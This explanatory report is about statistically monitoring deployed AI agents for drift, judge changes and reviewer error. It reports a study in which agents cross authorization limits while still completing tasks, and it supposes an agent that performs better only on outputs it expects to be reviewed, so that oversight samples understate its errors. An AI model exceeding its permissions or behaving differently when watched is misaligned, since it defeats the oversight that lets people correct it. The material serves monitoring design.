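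The lower threshold, however, becomes unreliable if errors are not independent. Xie points out that deployed language models produce dependent outputs, since users, tools and earlier responses all affect later ones. Suppose errors in the sample arrived in pairs, perhaps because one misread rule affected similar requests, but the overall rate stayed at 2%. With the lower threshold, the average interval between false alarms would fall from 10,000 reviews to about 1,500, or one false alarm a month. With the higher threshold, it would stay above 10,000. A true baseline of 3% instead of 2% would have a similar effect, and a trial with a few hundred cases can easily misestimate the baseline by that much. Seven days is therefore a reasonable planning figure until the organisation has enough past reviews to simulate realistic clusters of errors.

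A change in the mix of cases can also set off the alarm, even when the agent handles each type as well as before. Cordier and colleagues handle the equivalent problem in surgery by giving each patient an expected risk. If the retailer charted ordinary returns and damage claims together, it could give each case an expected error rate. In a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of error, a mistake on an ordinary return, expected 2.2% of the time, would add 0.67 to the score, and a mistake on a damage claim, expected 30% of the time, would add 0.43. A correctly handled ordinary return would subtract 0.02, and a correctly handled damage claim would subtract 0.26. A large increase in damage claims would then leave the score low unless the agent also got worse at handling them.

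### E-processes

The kind of e-process that Sadhuka and colleagues applied to single runs can also track an error rate from one review to the next. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, explain it as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed:

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × (1 + λrₜ), starting from E₀ = 1.

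Here r is the return on the latest review and λ is the size of the bet. For an error rate with a 2% baseline, r is 0.98 after an error and −0.02 after a correct output, so the average return is zero if the rate is still 2%. With λ at 2.04, an error triples the money and a correct output reduces it by 4%. Taking the logarithms of these two multipliers gives the CUSUM weights again, with ln 3 = 1.10 for an error.

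The alarm is raised when E reaches 1/α, where α is the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. For a 5% limit, the threshold is 20. The gambler may change λ between reviews, using only past results, so nobody has to know the new error rate in advance.

This works well when the organisation knows when a change may have happened. If it starts an e-process on the day it installs a new model and the error rate is 6% from then on, detection takes about 112 reviews, or just over two days. An e-process that has been running for months is much slower, because the gambler has lost nearly all their money while the agent was working normally. After 100 uneventful days, detecting the same rise would take about 3,640 reviews, or 73 days.

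For changes at an unknown time, Zhou and colleagues describe a remedy: stake a new unit at every review and add up the winnings of all the bets. The total follows

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × (1 + λrₜ), starting from M₀ = 0,

and an alarm at 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 reviews between false alarms. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. Taking the largest of the bets instead of their sum leads back to CUSUM. The sum has a practical advantage here. One error can at most triple the total, so the true average interval between false alarms lies between 10,000 and about 30,000 reviews, and the organisation gets a fairly tight threshold without simulation. The price is a weaker promise. Instead of a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm, the organisation accepts that one will come eventually.

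### Adding a judge's scores

People review only 50 of the day's 1,000 outputs, but an automated judge can score the other 950. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction-powered inference to raise an alarm sooner.

One method calculates an upper limit on the agent's normal error rate before deployment. At each step after that, it uses some new outputs with human labels and others with only the judge's scores to update a lower limit on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Even if the judge is poor, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set level, provided the labelled and unlabelled outputs at each step come from the same population. Choosing which outputs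 to label at random meets that condition.

In the language-model experiment, a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from general-knowledge, social and medical tests. Each step supplied one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200, the researchers introduced harder questions, which a larger related model had got wrong. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the judge and about step 530 with human labels alone. The judge therefore saved about 30 of the 250 labels that human labelling alone needed after the error rate passed the limit, or a little over half a day at 50 reviews a day.

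Zhang and colleagues compared five judges and found that better ones saved more. They either gave a judge's scores full weight throughout or adjusted the weight according to how well its recent scores had matched the labels.

| Judge | Average step of alarm, full weight | Average step of alarm, adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
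| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

At full weight, the weakest judge barely improved on human labels alone. Even with the strongest, the alarm came 170 steps after the limit was crossed. Most of these judges were far more capable than the model they were judging, an advantage that organisations with stronger agents may not have. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is generous, and a lower allowance would have delayed every alarm.

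The method also gets slower to detect drift the longer it runs, because it tests the average error rate since monitoring began, and a long good record dilutes a recent rise in errors. Suppose the agent in the worked example had a 2% error rate for 200 days before rising to 6%, and the tolerance was one percentage point. The average would take another 67 days to pass 3%, even if every output were reviewed without error. CUSUM would have raised the alarm in the first week after the rise. An organisation can restart the method every month, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

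### Looking for change without a quality label

Zhou and colleagues' own method looks for any change in a stream of text or images, without needing judgements of right or wrong. Before each new item arrives, the monitor uses earlier items to guess what has changed and turns that guess into a way of scoring items. For restaurant reviews, the score might reflect whether the text mentions the atmosphere. The monitor then scores the new item and subtracts the average score of a reference set collected before monitoring began. The method treats this difference as the return on a bet that the guess is right. If nothing has changed, the return is not positive on average, however the monitor guesses.

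The reference set only estimates what is normal, so the guarantee is approximate. In simulations, 30 reference items were enough to keep false alarms as rare as intended, but ten were too few when the target was 10,000 items between false alarms. The researchers compared several ways of guessing, including some that used numerical representations of the text and one that used yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model. The version with questions was the fastest to detect a rise from 52% to 88% in the share of restaurant reviews mentioning atmosphere. Monitors that adapted their guesses generally outperformed those that tracked a fixed feature.

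The most realistic test used an AI scribe, a system that drafts clinical notes, in the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco. Each item recorded the differences between the scribe's draft and the note the clinician signed. The supplier had updated the model on 25 February 2026, and the researchers drew notes from the 60 days before and after. The adaptive monitors detected the change, and the questions they learned showed that drafts now contained less unnecessary material. On average, the features related to such material appeared in 79% of notes before the update and 60% after. Many rheumatologists said the notes had improved.

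In this case the alarm detected an improvement. Yet clinicians who had begun to trust the scribe too much would also have edited less, and Zhou and colleagues list such automation bias among the possible causes of a shift. It is impossible to tell from the text alone whether the drafts improved or the clinicians read them less carefully. To find out, someone has to judge a random sample of notes from before and after the change.

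Quality can also fall without setting off the alarm. If the retailer shortens its returns window and the agent keeps applying the old rule, the requests and replies look the same as before, so the monitor detects nothing. Such a monitor can show supervisors where to look, but it can't replace their sample. The language model that answers the yes-or-no questions can also change, as a judge can, and that change alone can set off the alarm.

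### Changes that a sample hardly sees

Suppose gift-card refunds make up 2% of the 1,000 daily outputs, so supervisors see about one in their daily sample of 50. If the error rate for these refunds jumps from 2% to 50%, the overall rate rises only to 2.96%. Even a CUSUM tuned to exactly that rise needs about 4,500 reviews, or 90 days, to detect it. Li found that pooled monitoring never detected mild drift confined to one stratum. A separate CUSUM for gift-card refunds, tuned to a 50% error rate, needs seven or eight gift-card reviews, which takes about a week with the same daily sample.

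Using separate charts doesn't have to increase false alarms. If each of 50 charts averages at least 10,000 of its own reviews between false alarms, the 50 together produce no more than one per 10,000 reviews. But separate charts are slow to detect a modest rise in a small stratum. At one review a day, a rise from 2% to 6% takes almost a year to detect, so a small stratum where such a rise would be harmful needs a larger sample.

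Charts are also too slow to detect increases in rare, severe failures. If disclosures of private data rose from one output in 10,000 to one in 1,000, CUSUM would need about 6,600 reviews, or 131 days, to detect the increase. One confirmed case of such a failure should be enough to start an investigation.

Slow drift is dangerous mainly when the baseline moves with it. Suppose the error rate rises by 0.02 percentage points a day, from 2% to 6% over 200 days. Each month's rate is about 0.6 points higher than the last, little more than the standard error of the difference between two months of 1,500 reviews each. A supervisor who compares each month only with the previous one will probably see nothing unusual. With the baseline fixed at 2%, the CUSUM from the example would raise an alarm after about four months, when the error rate had reached roughly 4.5%. By then the agent would have made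 about 1,500 extra errors, so a fixed baseline limits the harm from slow drift but doesn't prevent it.

### Departures hidden by a good final output

A chart can record only what reviewers look at. If they read only the final answer, they won't see whether the agent opened confidential files to produce it. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. They define authorization drift as an agent going beyond its permissions during a run without any attacker telling it to. In their opening example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact details it needs but also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox.

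The researchers built 648 tasks in seven fields, such as finance and security. They designed each task to have a permitted route that could complete it with some effort, and a tempting shortcut that broke the limits. They tested 13 models in 25,207 runs. A fixed rule compared each tool call with a list of violations, and a language model judged whether the agent had completed the task.

| Model | Completed the task | Crossed a limit | Completed the task without crossing a limit |
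|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.3% | 25.0% | 62.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 both completed the task and crossed a limit in 52% of all its runs. A reviewer who read only the results would have approved those runs. Replacing a model can also improve final outputs while making conduct worse. Moving from the Mistral model to the Qwen one would cut failed tasks from 18.7% to 7.5% but more than double the runs that crossed a limit.

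These rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the researchers designed every task to tempt them. Some violations may also have been hard to avoid. Cao and colleagues report that for 86% of the tasks they analysed, at least one run finished within the limits, but a human check of 20 tasks found the permitted route feasible in only 70%. The rule also detects only the violations on its list.

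Reviewers who skim only the last few steps of a run would miss much of the excessive data collection, which tended to occur between a fifth and halfway through. Agents exceeded the scope of the task or carried on too long mostly in the second half, and their use of forbidden tools peaked after 70% of the run. Software can check the tool calls in all 1,000 daily runs against a list of permissions, and the share of runs with a violation can have its own chart. Supervisors then need to read complete logs for some of the sample, to look for violations the list doesn't cover.

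### If the agent behaves differently under review

All these calculations assume that the agent makes errors as often in the cases people review as in the rest. Suppose the agent can tell which outputs supervisors will read, and gets 2% of those wrong but 10% of the others. With 5% of outputs under review, its true error rate is 9.6%. The charts would still show about 2%, and reviewing 200 cases a day instead of 50 would make that estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

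An agent can't treat sampled cases differently if software selects them at random after the agent has finished, from complete logs that the agent can't alter. This protection fails if sampled cases carry a visible label, pass through a separate system or always come from the same hour. It is also harder to arrange when a person must approve actions in advance, because the agent may learn which payments always wait for approval.

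An organisation usually measures the baseline error rate during the trial, when people review everything. If the rate jumps in the first week after full review ends, the agent may have behaved differently during the trial, even though its model, tools and cases haven't changed. To check, the organisation can compare the sample with evidence that doesn't depend on supervisor review, such as reversed payments or corrections by other departments. That evidence is incomplete, but if it worsens while the error rate in reviewed cases stays at 2%, the sample may no longer represent the agent's work.

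## Finding what changed and restoring human review

When a chart of quality scores triggers an alarm, the agent may have got worse, its cases may have got harder, or the judge that produces the scores may have started marking differently. If the retailer rolls back its agent when only the judge has changed, it loses a working version for no benefit. If it attributes the alarm to the judge when the agent is at fault, the agent keeps issuing wrong refunds. A changed judge can't affect supervisors' scores, but at 13 reviews a day those scores can take weeks to show a change, so the first alarm will often come from the judge's scores.

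### Anchors that only the judge can move

Li distinguishes a change in the judge from other causes with an anchor set, a fixed set of human-labeled cases that the judge regularly re-scores. The retailer could set aside 200 past refunds and have both its supervisors and its judge rate them from 0 to 1. Suppose the supervisors' average is 0.80 and the judge's is 0.85. This gap of 0.05 is harmless as long as it stays the same. After every fifth live case, software gives the judge one randomly chosen anchor and records the gap again. Only a change in the judge can change the gap, because the 200 refunds and their labels stay the same even if the agent gets worse or damage claims triple.

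Two monitors run side by side. The main one follows the judge's scores on live cases and raises an alarm when they fall. The other follows the gap on the anchors, in both directions. Both are e-processes with a set limit on false alarms. A rule then compares the times of the two alarms. It uses a guard window, the number of cases to wait after a main alarm before attributing the fall in scores to the system.

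| Main alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| Yes | No, or only after the guard window | System |
| No | Yes | Judge |
| Yes | Before the main alarm or within the guard window | Judge |

"System" here means everything except the judge, so a "system" verdict can mean that the agent got worse or that the cases got harder. When both alarms go off close together, the verdict is "judge", because scores from a changed judge are poor evidence that the agent got worse.

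### What Li's experiments found

Li tested the rule on simulated streams built from two public datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (1,498 chatbot answers) and TL;DR (1,498 summaries of online posts). Each stream had 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300, and Li ran each condition 60 times. A cheap Gemini model scored every item. A stronger model, the judge in question, scored 30% of the items and re-scored one of 200 anchors at every fifth item.

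Two of the judge changes were real. In one, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. In the other, the model stayed the same, but its new prompt included instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. This lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on the answers and by 0.10 to 0.23 on the summaries.

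| Condition and result | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No change: verdict "none" | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Worse outputs only: verdict "system" | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| New judge model: verdict "judge" | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt: verdict "judge", guard window of 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The figure of 60 out of 60 slightly overstates how well detection worked. Li's comparison with older methods puts the detection rate at 97%, apparently because it excludes two alarms that came before the judge had changed. The effect of the new judge model was never wrongly attributed to the system, partly because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores and a more generous judge raises them.

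The stricter prompt is a harder test because it biases the main monitor towards wrongly blaming the system. In half of those 120 runs the outputs had also got worse, and Li counts "judge" as the right answer there too. A "judge" verdict therefore doesn't rule out a change in the agent, and supervisors still have to read a random sample to check for one.

The repeated rolling-window test, which is the usual industry practice, did much worse on the same anchor scores, raising false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams of answers and 67% of those of summaries. Li also tried Page–Hinkley, a classical detector related to CUSUM, after setting its threshold on 60 unchanged streams. It kept false alarms to 8% on answers and 3% on summaries, but it detected the new judge model in only 8% of runs on answers and 40% on summaries. It did better with larger changes, detecting the stricter prompt in 65%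 of runs on answers and 100% on summaries.

The main monitor missed 17 of the 60 real declines in the answers. Li had made these declines hard to detect by confining them to one topic and choosing outputs that the cheap model overrated. Pooling all topics made detection worse. With the strong judge scoring 30% of items, a pooled monitor missed a mild decline in every run, while separate monitors for each topic caught it in about 72% of runs. The pooled monitor caught a severe decline in 42% of runs, and the separate monitors caught it in 95%. Separate monitors also show the retailer which topic to return to full review.

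This set-up cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, or roughly $1.00 instead of $1.56 per 1,000 outputs at Li's prices. A version costing 21% as much missed most declines. Those dollar figures are based on about 600 tokens (word fragments) of input per judgement, and an agent's full log can be far longer. For short outputs, labelling the anchors is the bigger expense, since 200 labels at the retailer's €1.20 each cost €240.

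### Re-scoring the anchors often enough

A change in the judge affects both monitors, so the diagnosis depends on which one raises an alarm first. If the main monitor's alarm comes too far ahead of the anchor monitor's, the rule attributes the change to the system. Li showed this by using only 50 anchors and re-scoring one every 20 items. After a large artificial change in the judge, the anchor monitor took about 420 items to raise an alarm, compared with 120 in the standard set-up. The rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on answers and 58 of 60 on summaries.

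A more sensitive main monitor can make attribution worse. With the stricter prompt, a guard window of 50 and anchors re-scored every five items, the share of judge changes wrongly blamed on the system rose from 3% with the least sensitive main monitor to 33% with the most sensitive. An organisation that has its judge score more live cases should also re-score anchors more often.

A longer guard window also helps. On answers, widening it from 50 items to 300 raised correct verdicts for the stricter prompt from 91 to 110 of 120, without reducing the number of real declines detected. But it also delays a verdict against the system. Reaching 300 items takes about seven hours at 1,000 outputs a day, but 15 days for an agent that reviews 20 contracts a day. An organisation that can't wait could re-score all 200 anchors as soon as the main alarm sounds, for about 31 cents at Li's prices.

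That shortcut requires knowing how much an unchanged judge's scores vary. In Li's simulations the scores didn't vary, because the program reused stored ones. A live judge can score the same case differently on two calls, so the retailer should score the anchors several times at the start to establish a normal range.

### When the anchors themselves go wrong

Frozen labels can go out of date. Suppose the retailer shortens its returns window to 14 days and tells the judge. The judge now rightly rejects an old refund made on day 20, but the anchor's label still marks the refund as correct. The gap widens, and the rule reports that the judge has changed. Li recommends relabelling anchors periodically against the current standard.

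Anchors can also stop resembling live cases. Medical laboratories have the same problem with control samples, which are materials of known content used to check instruments. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, a review of laboratory practice, explains that a control that reacts differently from patients' samples can cause false alarms and hide real errors. If the retailer's anchors include no gift-card refunds, the anchor checks will miss a judge that becomes lenient only on those refunds. Even if the anchors do include them, Li's method pools anchors across topics, so it is weaker at detecting a change in only one topic.

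*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that uses an LLM to judge the explanations shown with its recommendations. Each week, people label a fresh set of about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer catalogue items. The company scores both the judge and each human rater against the raters' majority label, so the standard for the judge reflects how much the raters disagree with one another. If the judge drifts, the team retunes it, has people review the new scoring instructions before release, and keeps the old ones in case it needs to revert.

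Fresh cases keep the test relevant, but agreement may fall because the cases are unfamiliar, even if the judge hasn't changed. To check whether the judge has changed, the retailer can keep a fixed set of cases. It can replace that set from time to time, having the same judge score both the old and new sets before retiring the old one.

### Telling a worse agent from harder cases

After a "system" verdict, the retailer has to find out whether the agent or its cases changed. *WATCH* (2025), a method for monitoring prediction models, runs two monitors. One follows only the inputs, while the other follows how inputs relate to outcomes and adapts to mild changes in the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the method attributes the problem to a large shift in the inputs. If only the second does, the method attributes it to a change in the relation between inputs and right answers. For an agent, an alarm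 from only the second monitor could mean a new returns rule or a silent model update. The inputs may also shift in the same week that the agent gets worse.

Replaying old cases is a more direct way to find out what changed. Developers can run the current agent, with its current tools, on past refunds whose right answers they know, using a copy of the customer records so that no money moves. If the agent fails cases it used to get right, something in the agent or its tools has changed. If it does as well as before, harder cases or a new rule is the more likely explanation.

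A replay that shows no fault can mislead if the test conditions differ from live use. When users complained about Claude Code in March 2026, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the faults at first. An unrelated display change hid the bug in idle sessions from most command-line users, and the bug took more than a week to find and confirm.

Three separate changes caused the complaints. They lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, and only the first two overlapped. Because each affected a different group of users, together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Sorting errors by date, task type and software version can separate such causes. Anthropic found the harmful length instruction by removing lines from the agent's instructions and measuring the effect of each removal.

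### Containing the fault

The retailer shouldn't wait for a diagnosis before limiting the damage. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) divides the response to an agent's mistake into containment (stopping the harm), recovery (restoring a safe state) and eradication (preventing a repeat). The paper's software has the agent check for listed incidents after it uses a tool, undo any harm, and write a rule that blocks similar plans in future. In tests on three types of agent, each stage succeeded more than 90% of the time. This approach suits incidents visible within a single run, such as a sensitive file copied to an open folder, but it can't detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6%, which is visible only across many runs.

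To contain drift, the retailer holds the affected stratum's outputs until a person approves them, much as Dodge's plan returns to full inspection. Other strata can stay on sampling if their charts look normal. If there aren't enough reviewers, the retailer can restore an earlier version of the agent or send some cases to staff.

Supervisors should also confirm the alarm. Medical laboratories do this by testing a fresh vial of control material, since the old one may have spoiled. They don't just retest the old vial, because a second reading will probably fall within the limits by chance. Similarly, the retailer can have a second supervisor re-read the recorded errors without seeing the first verdicts, in case the first reviewer has become stricter.

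A "judge" verdict needs a different response. Under *Meeting test method requirements for equipment out of calibration*, guidance from Australia's laboratory accreditation body, NATA, a laboratory with a faulty instrument stops issuing reports, recalibrates or replaces the instrument, and works out how far the fault affected results. It reissues the reports with an explanation if the effect was minimal, and withdraws them if the fault would change the results. The retailer would likewise have to recalculate any error rate that relied on the judge's old accuracy. Estimates that PPI++ corrected with fresh random human labels stay valid, though they may be less precise.

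### How far back to recheck

When a control test fails, US federal regulations (eCFR) require a medical laboratory to evaluate every patient result since the last acceptable run. The international standard quoted in *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* calls for laboratories to correct the fault before re-examining samples. That order makes sense when the same machine repeats the test, but supervisors can recheck an agent's refunds at once because they don't need the agent to do it.

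When reviewers check only a sample of an agent's runs, it is not obvious which run was the last acceptable one. Laboratories often work backwards, retesting in batches of ten until a whole batch needs no correction, but this fails when errors are uncommon. At a 6% error rate, 54% of batches of ten contain no errors, so the search would stop after about 19 outputs on average, even if the fault had lasted for weeks.

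*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a method for calculating which starting dates for a change remain plausible after an alarm. For each possible date, the method tests whether the observations from then until the alarm look like one unchanging process. If the real change came later, those observations mix good results with bad ones, and strong enough evidence of this rules the date out. Rechecking starts from the earliest remaining date. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) describes an earlier version that also works with any detector, including CUSUM.

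A simpler rule based on the same logic works when the error rates are known. Suppose the normal rate is 2% and the new one is at least 6%. The retailer can rule out a starting date if the reviews from that date to any later point are at least 20 times as likely under 2% as under 6%. Starting from that date, 72 correct outputs in a row are enough, because (0.98 ÷ 0.94)⁷² is about 20. If reviews are independent and the alarm was real, the rule has at most a 5% chance of excluding the true date. The rule assumes a single change, so the retailer should look back further if the error rate drifted gradually.

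Some errors call for a search by person instead of by date. If a laboratory finds a high-grade lesion or cancer on a patient's cervical smear, the US rules require it to review that patient's available negative smears from the previous five years. Similarly, if the retailer finds one disclosure of private data, it should search all its logs for the same pattern.

### Changes known in advance

An organisation that plans to install a new model version knows when the risk will begin, so it should run a new trial without waiting for an alarm. The scope of the trial depends on what changes. In a regulated product, a significant shift in behaviour may require a new assessment or even a notice to the regulator, according to *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*.

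| Planned change | What to test before release |
|---|---|
| New model or general instructions | Every stratum, on new cases |
| New tool or source document | The strata that use it |
| New judge model or prompt | All anchors under both judges, then the new judge's error rates |
| New business rule | The affected strata, after relabelling old cases and anchors |

A trial may miss a fault, as Anthropic's weeks of testing did with the length instruction. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. For changes that might reduce the agent's intelligence, it is adding waiting periods and gradual releases. The retailer could give a new version 10% of cases at first, review all of them, and keep the old version running for the rest.

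### From an alarm to restored sampling

Suppose the agent also handles 200 exchanges a day, and supervisors read 20 of them at random. The agent normally gets 2% wrong. A wrong exchange costs €24, so the retailer has set its error limit at 5% (1.20 ÷ 24). On the evening of day 100, the CUSUM chart for exchanges raises an alarm.

A second supervisor re-reads the 21 recorded errors and confirms 20. From day 101 the software holds every exchange for approval, which takes ten hours of staff time a day. The retailer also uses its judge to hold suspicious exchanges, so a more lenient judge could have let more errors through, but the judge's scores on the anchors haven't changed. Developers then replay 300 old exchanges. The agent got 6 of them wrong before and now gets 18 wrong, because it corrected 2 of the old errors but made 14 new ones. If nothing had changed, a split this uneven would occur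 about once in 240 such replays, so the agent or one of its tools is at fault.

The reviews rule out every starting date before day 76. There were 5,000 exchanges in the 25 days from then to the alarm, and supervisors have read 500 of them. Checking the other 4,500 would take 225 hours and cost €5,400.

On day 102, developers find that a supplier's update on day 84 stopped the price tool from applying discounts. The fault affects only exchanges for a more expensive item, which make up 30% of the total. The logs list 1,020 of these exchanges from day 84 to day 100. Supervisors have already read 102 of them, and rechecking the other 918 takes 46 hours and costs about €1,100. If the update explains the whole rise to 6%, those 918 contain about 140 errors, worth roughly €3,400. Rechecking pays for itself if the retailer can recover a third of that amount.

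The update may not explain everything, so supervisors also read a random sample of 200 from the other 3,582 unread exchanges. They find five errors, compared with the four they would expect at the normal error rate. In all, they recheck 1,118 past outputs instead of 4,500.

After developers repair the price tool, the agent has to qualify again. Staff are already reviewing every exchange, so the new test requires no extra reviews. The retailer decides beforehand to use the next 300 exchanges and allow at most eight errors. Passing would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. An agent whose error rate is back to 2% has an 85% chance of passing, while one still at 6% has less than a 1% chance.

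Supervisors find seven errors in a day and a half, and the retailer goes back to sampling exchanges. It resets the chart's score to zero but keeps the 2% baseline. For the first month, supervisors read 40 exchanges a day instead of 20, so they would detect another rise to 6% in about nine days instead of 17.

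## Checking that human reviewers catch errors

Every estimate so far depends on supervisors recognising a wrong decision when they read one. If they catch half the errors, an agent that gets 4% of refunds wrong appears to get 2% wrong, and the retailer leaves it on sampling even though it has broken the 3% limit. Reviewers can also flag decisions that were right. The rate they record is

recorded rate = c × p + f × (1 − p),

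where p is the true error rate, c is the catch rate and f is the share of right decisions they wrongly flag. With p at 4%, c at 50% and f at 1%, supervisors record 2.96%, and about a third of their recorded errors aren't errors. A second look at every flagged case removes the wrong flags, but nobody takes a second look at the errors that got through.

A falling catch rate can also hide drift. If the agent's error rate doubles from 2% to 4% while the supervisors' catch rate halves from 80% to 40%, the recorded error rate stays at 1.6%, so a CUSUM chart of recorded errors won't show the change.

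### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people stop a dangerous action. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested the same commands on its automated classifier, which can block an agent's actions.

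| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89%. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, so having people this inattentive review what the check missed would have raised the combined catch rate by about half a percentage point. The testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

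With so many testers, sampling error is small (the 95% interval for 13.6% is 11.6% to 15.8%), but the setting may have changed how careful they were. Nothing in the test environment belonged to the testers, so a deleted database would not have affected them, and some may have reasonably assumed that no command there could do harm. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The experiment can't show which effect was stronger.

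Each tester also saw only one dangerous command. The fall from 17% to 5% is therefore a difference between groups of testers, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. A single command also cannot show whether a person who catches one mistake becomes more alert to the next.

The difference in tasks could also make the catch rate of the retailer's supervisors far higher than 13.6%. They spend three minutes on a refund and have no other work to finish at the same time, whereas approving one command in the middle of a coding job takes seconds.

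Finally, Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the automated check the default. A gap of 800 commands to 6 is much too large to be due to chance, but the company's choice of commands and setting could have widened it. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, agreed in a blog post of the same title that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but noted that the check still missed 11%.

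Low catch rates can make approval cost more than it saves. Checking a damage claim saves the retailer €12 if supervisors catch every error, but only €1.63 at a 13.6% catch rate and €0.60 at 5%. Each check costs €1.20, so it loses money when the catch rate is below 10%.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Other studies found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a timed browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants judged equal numbers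 of unsafe and legitimate requests.

| Study | Share of requests that people should refuse | Share of those that they refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Wauters | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompt | 50% | 45.0% |
| The same study, most informative prompt | 50% | 75.8% |

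The table can't isolate a cause because the studies differ in too many ways. In Yan's study, for example, the extra actions included phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved and some may have welcomed. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied the share of targets directly and found that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Errors are rare once an agent has passed its trial, so its reviewers are working in the condition where people miss the most. A catch rate measured on damage claims, where 30% are wrong, probably overstates the rate on ordinary returns, where 2.2% are wrong.

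Adding reviewers doesn't always help. In the same experiment, pooling several people's judgements generally reduced misses, but not in one condition where only 10% of cases were targets and individuals already missed more than half of them. A majority vote reduces misses only when each reviewer catches more than half of the errors. If three independent reviewers each catch 60%, the majority catches 65%, but if they each catch 40%, the majority catches only 35%. When errors are rare, it is better to send a case to a senior colleague if any one of the three reviewers objects. At 40% each, this would catch 78% of errors, though it would also raise more false alarms.

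How well reviewers catch errors also depends on what they can see. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24% with the most informative one. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging the same facts from a chronological log into the paper's consequence-oriented design lowered unsafe approvals by a further 8 points, but that drop could be due to chance. Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%.

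*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 31 of those, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. For the same reason, a refund prompt should include the purchase date, the rule the agent applied and the amount, so that the supervisor can check the agent's decision.

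### From approving actions to monitoring runs

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the figure at 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of commands.

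Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They evidently engage more with a plan for the whole job than with individual commands, which is a good reason to ask for their judgement at the planning stage. But someone can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors either.

Many users stop answering prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust. Automatic approval contributed to the damage in 80 of the 290 reports of file damage. Those reports come from people who suffered damage, so they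 can't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

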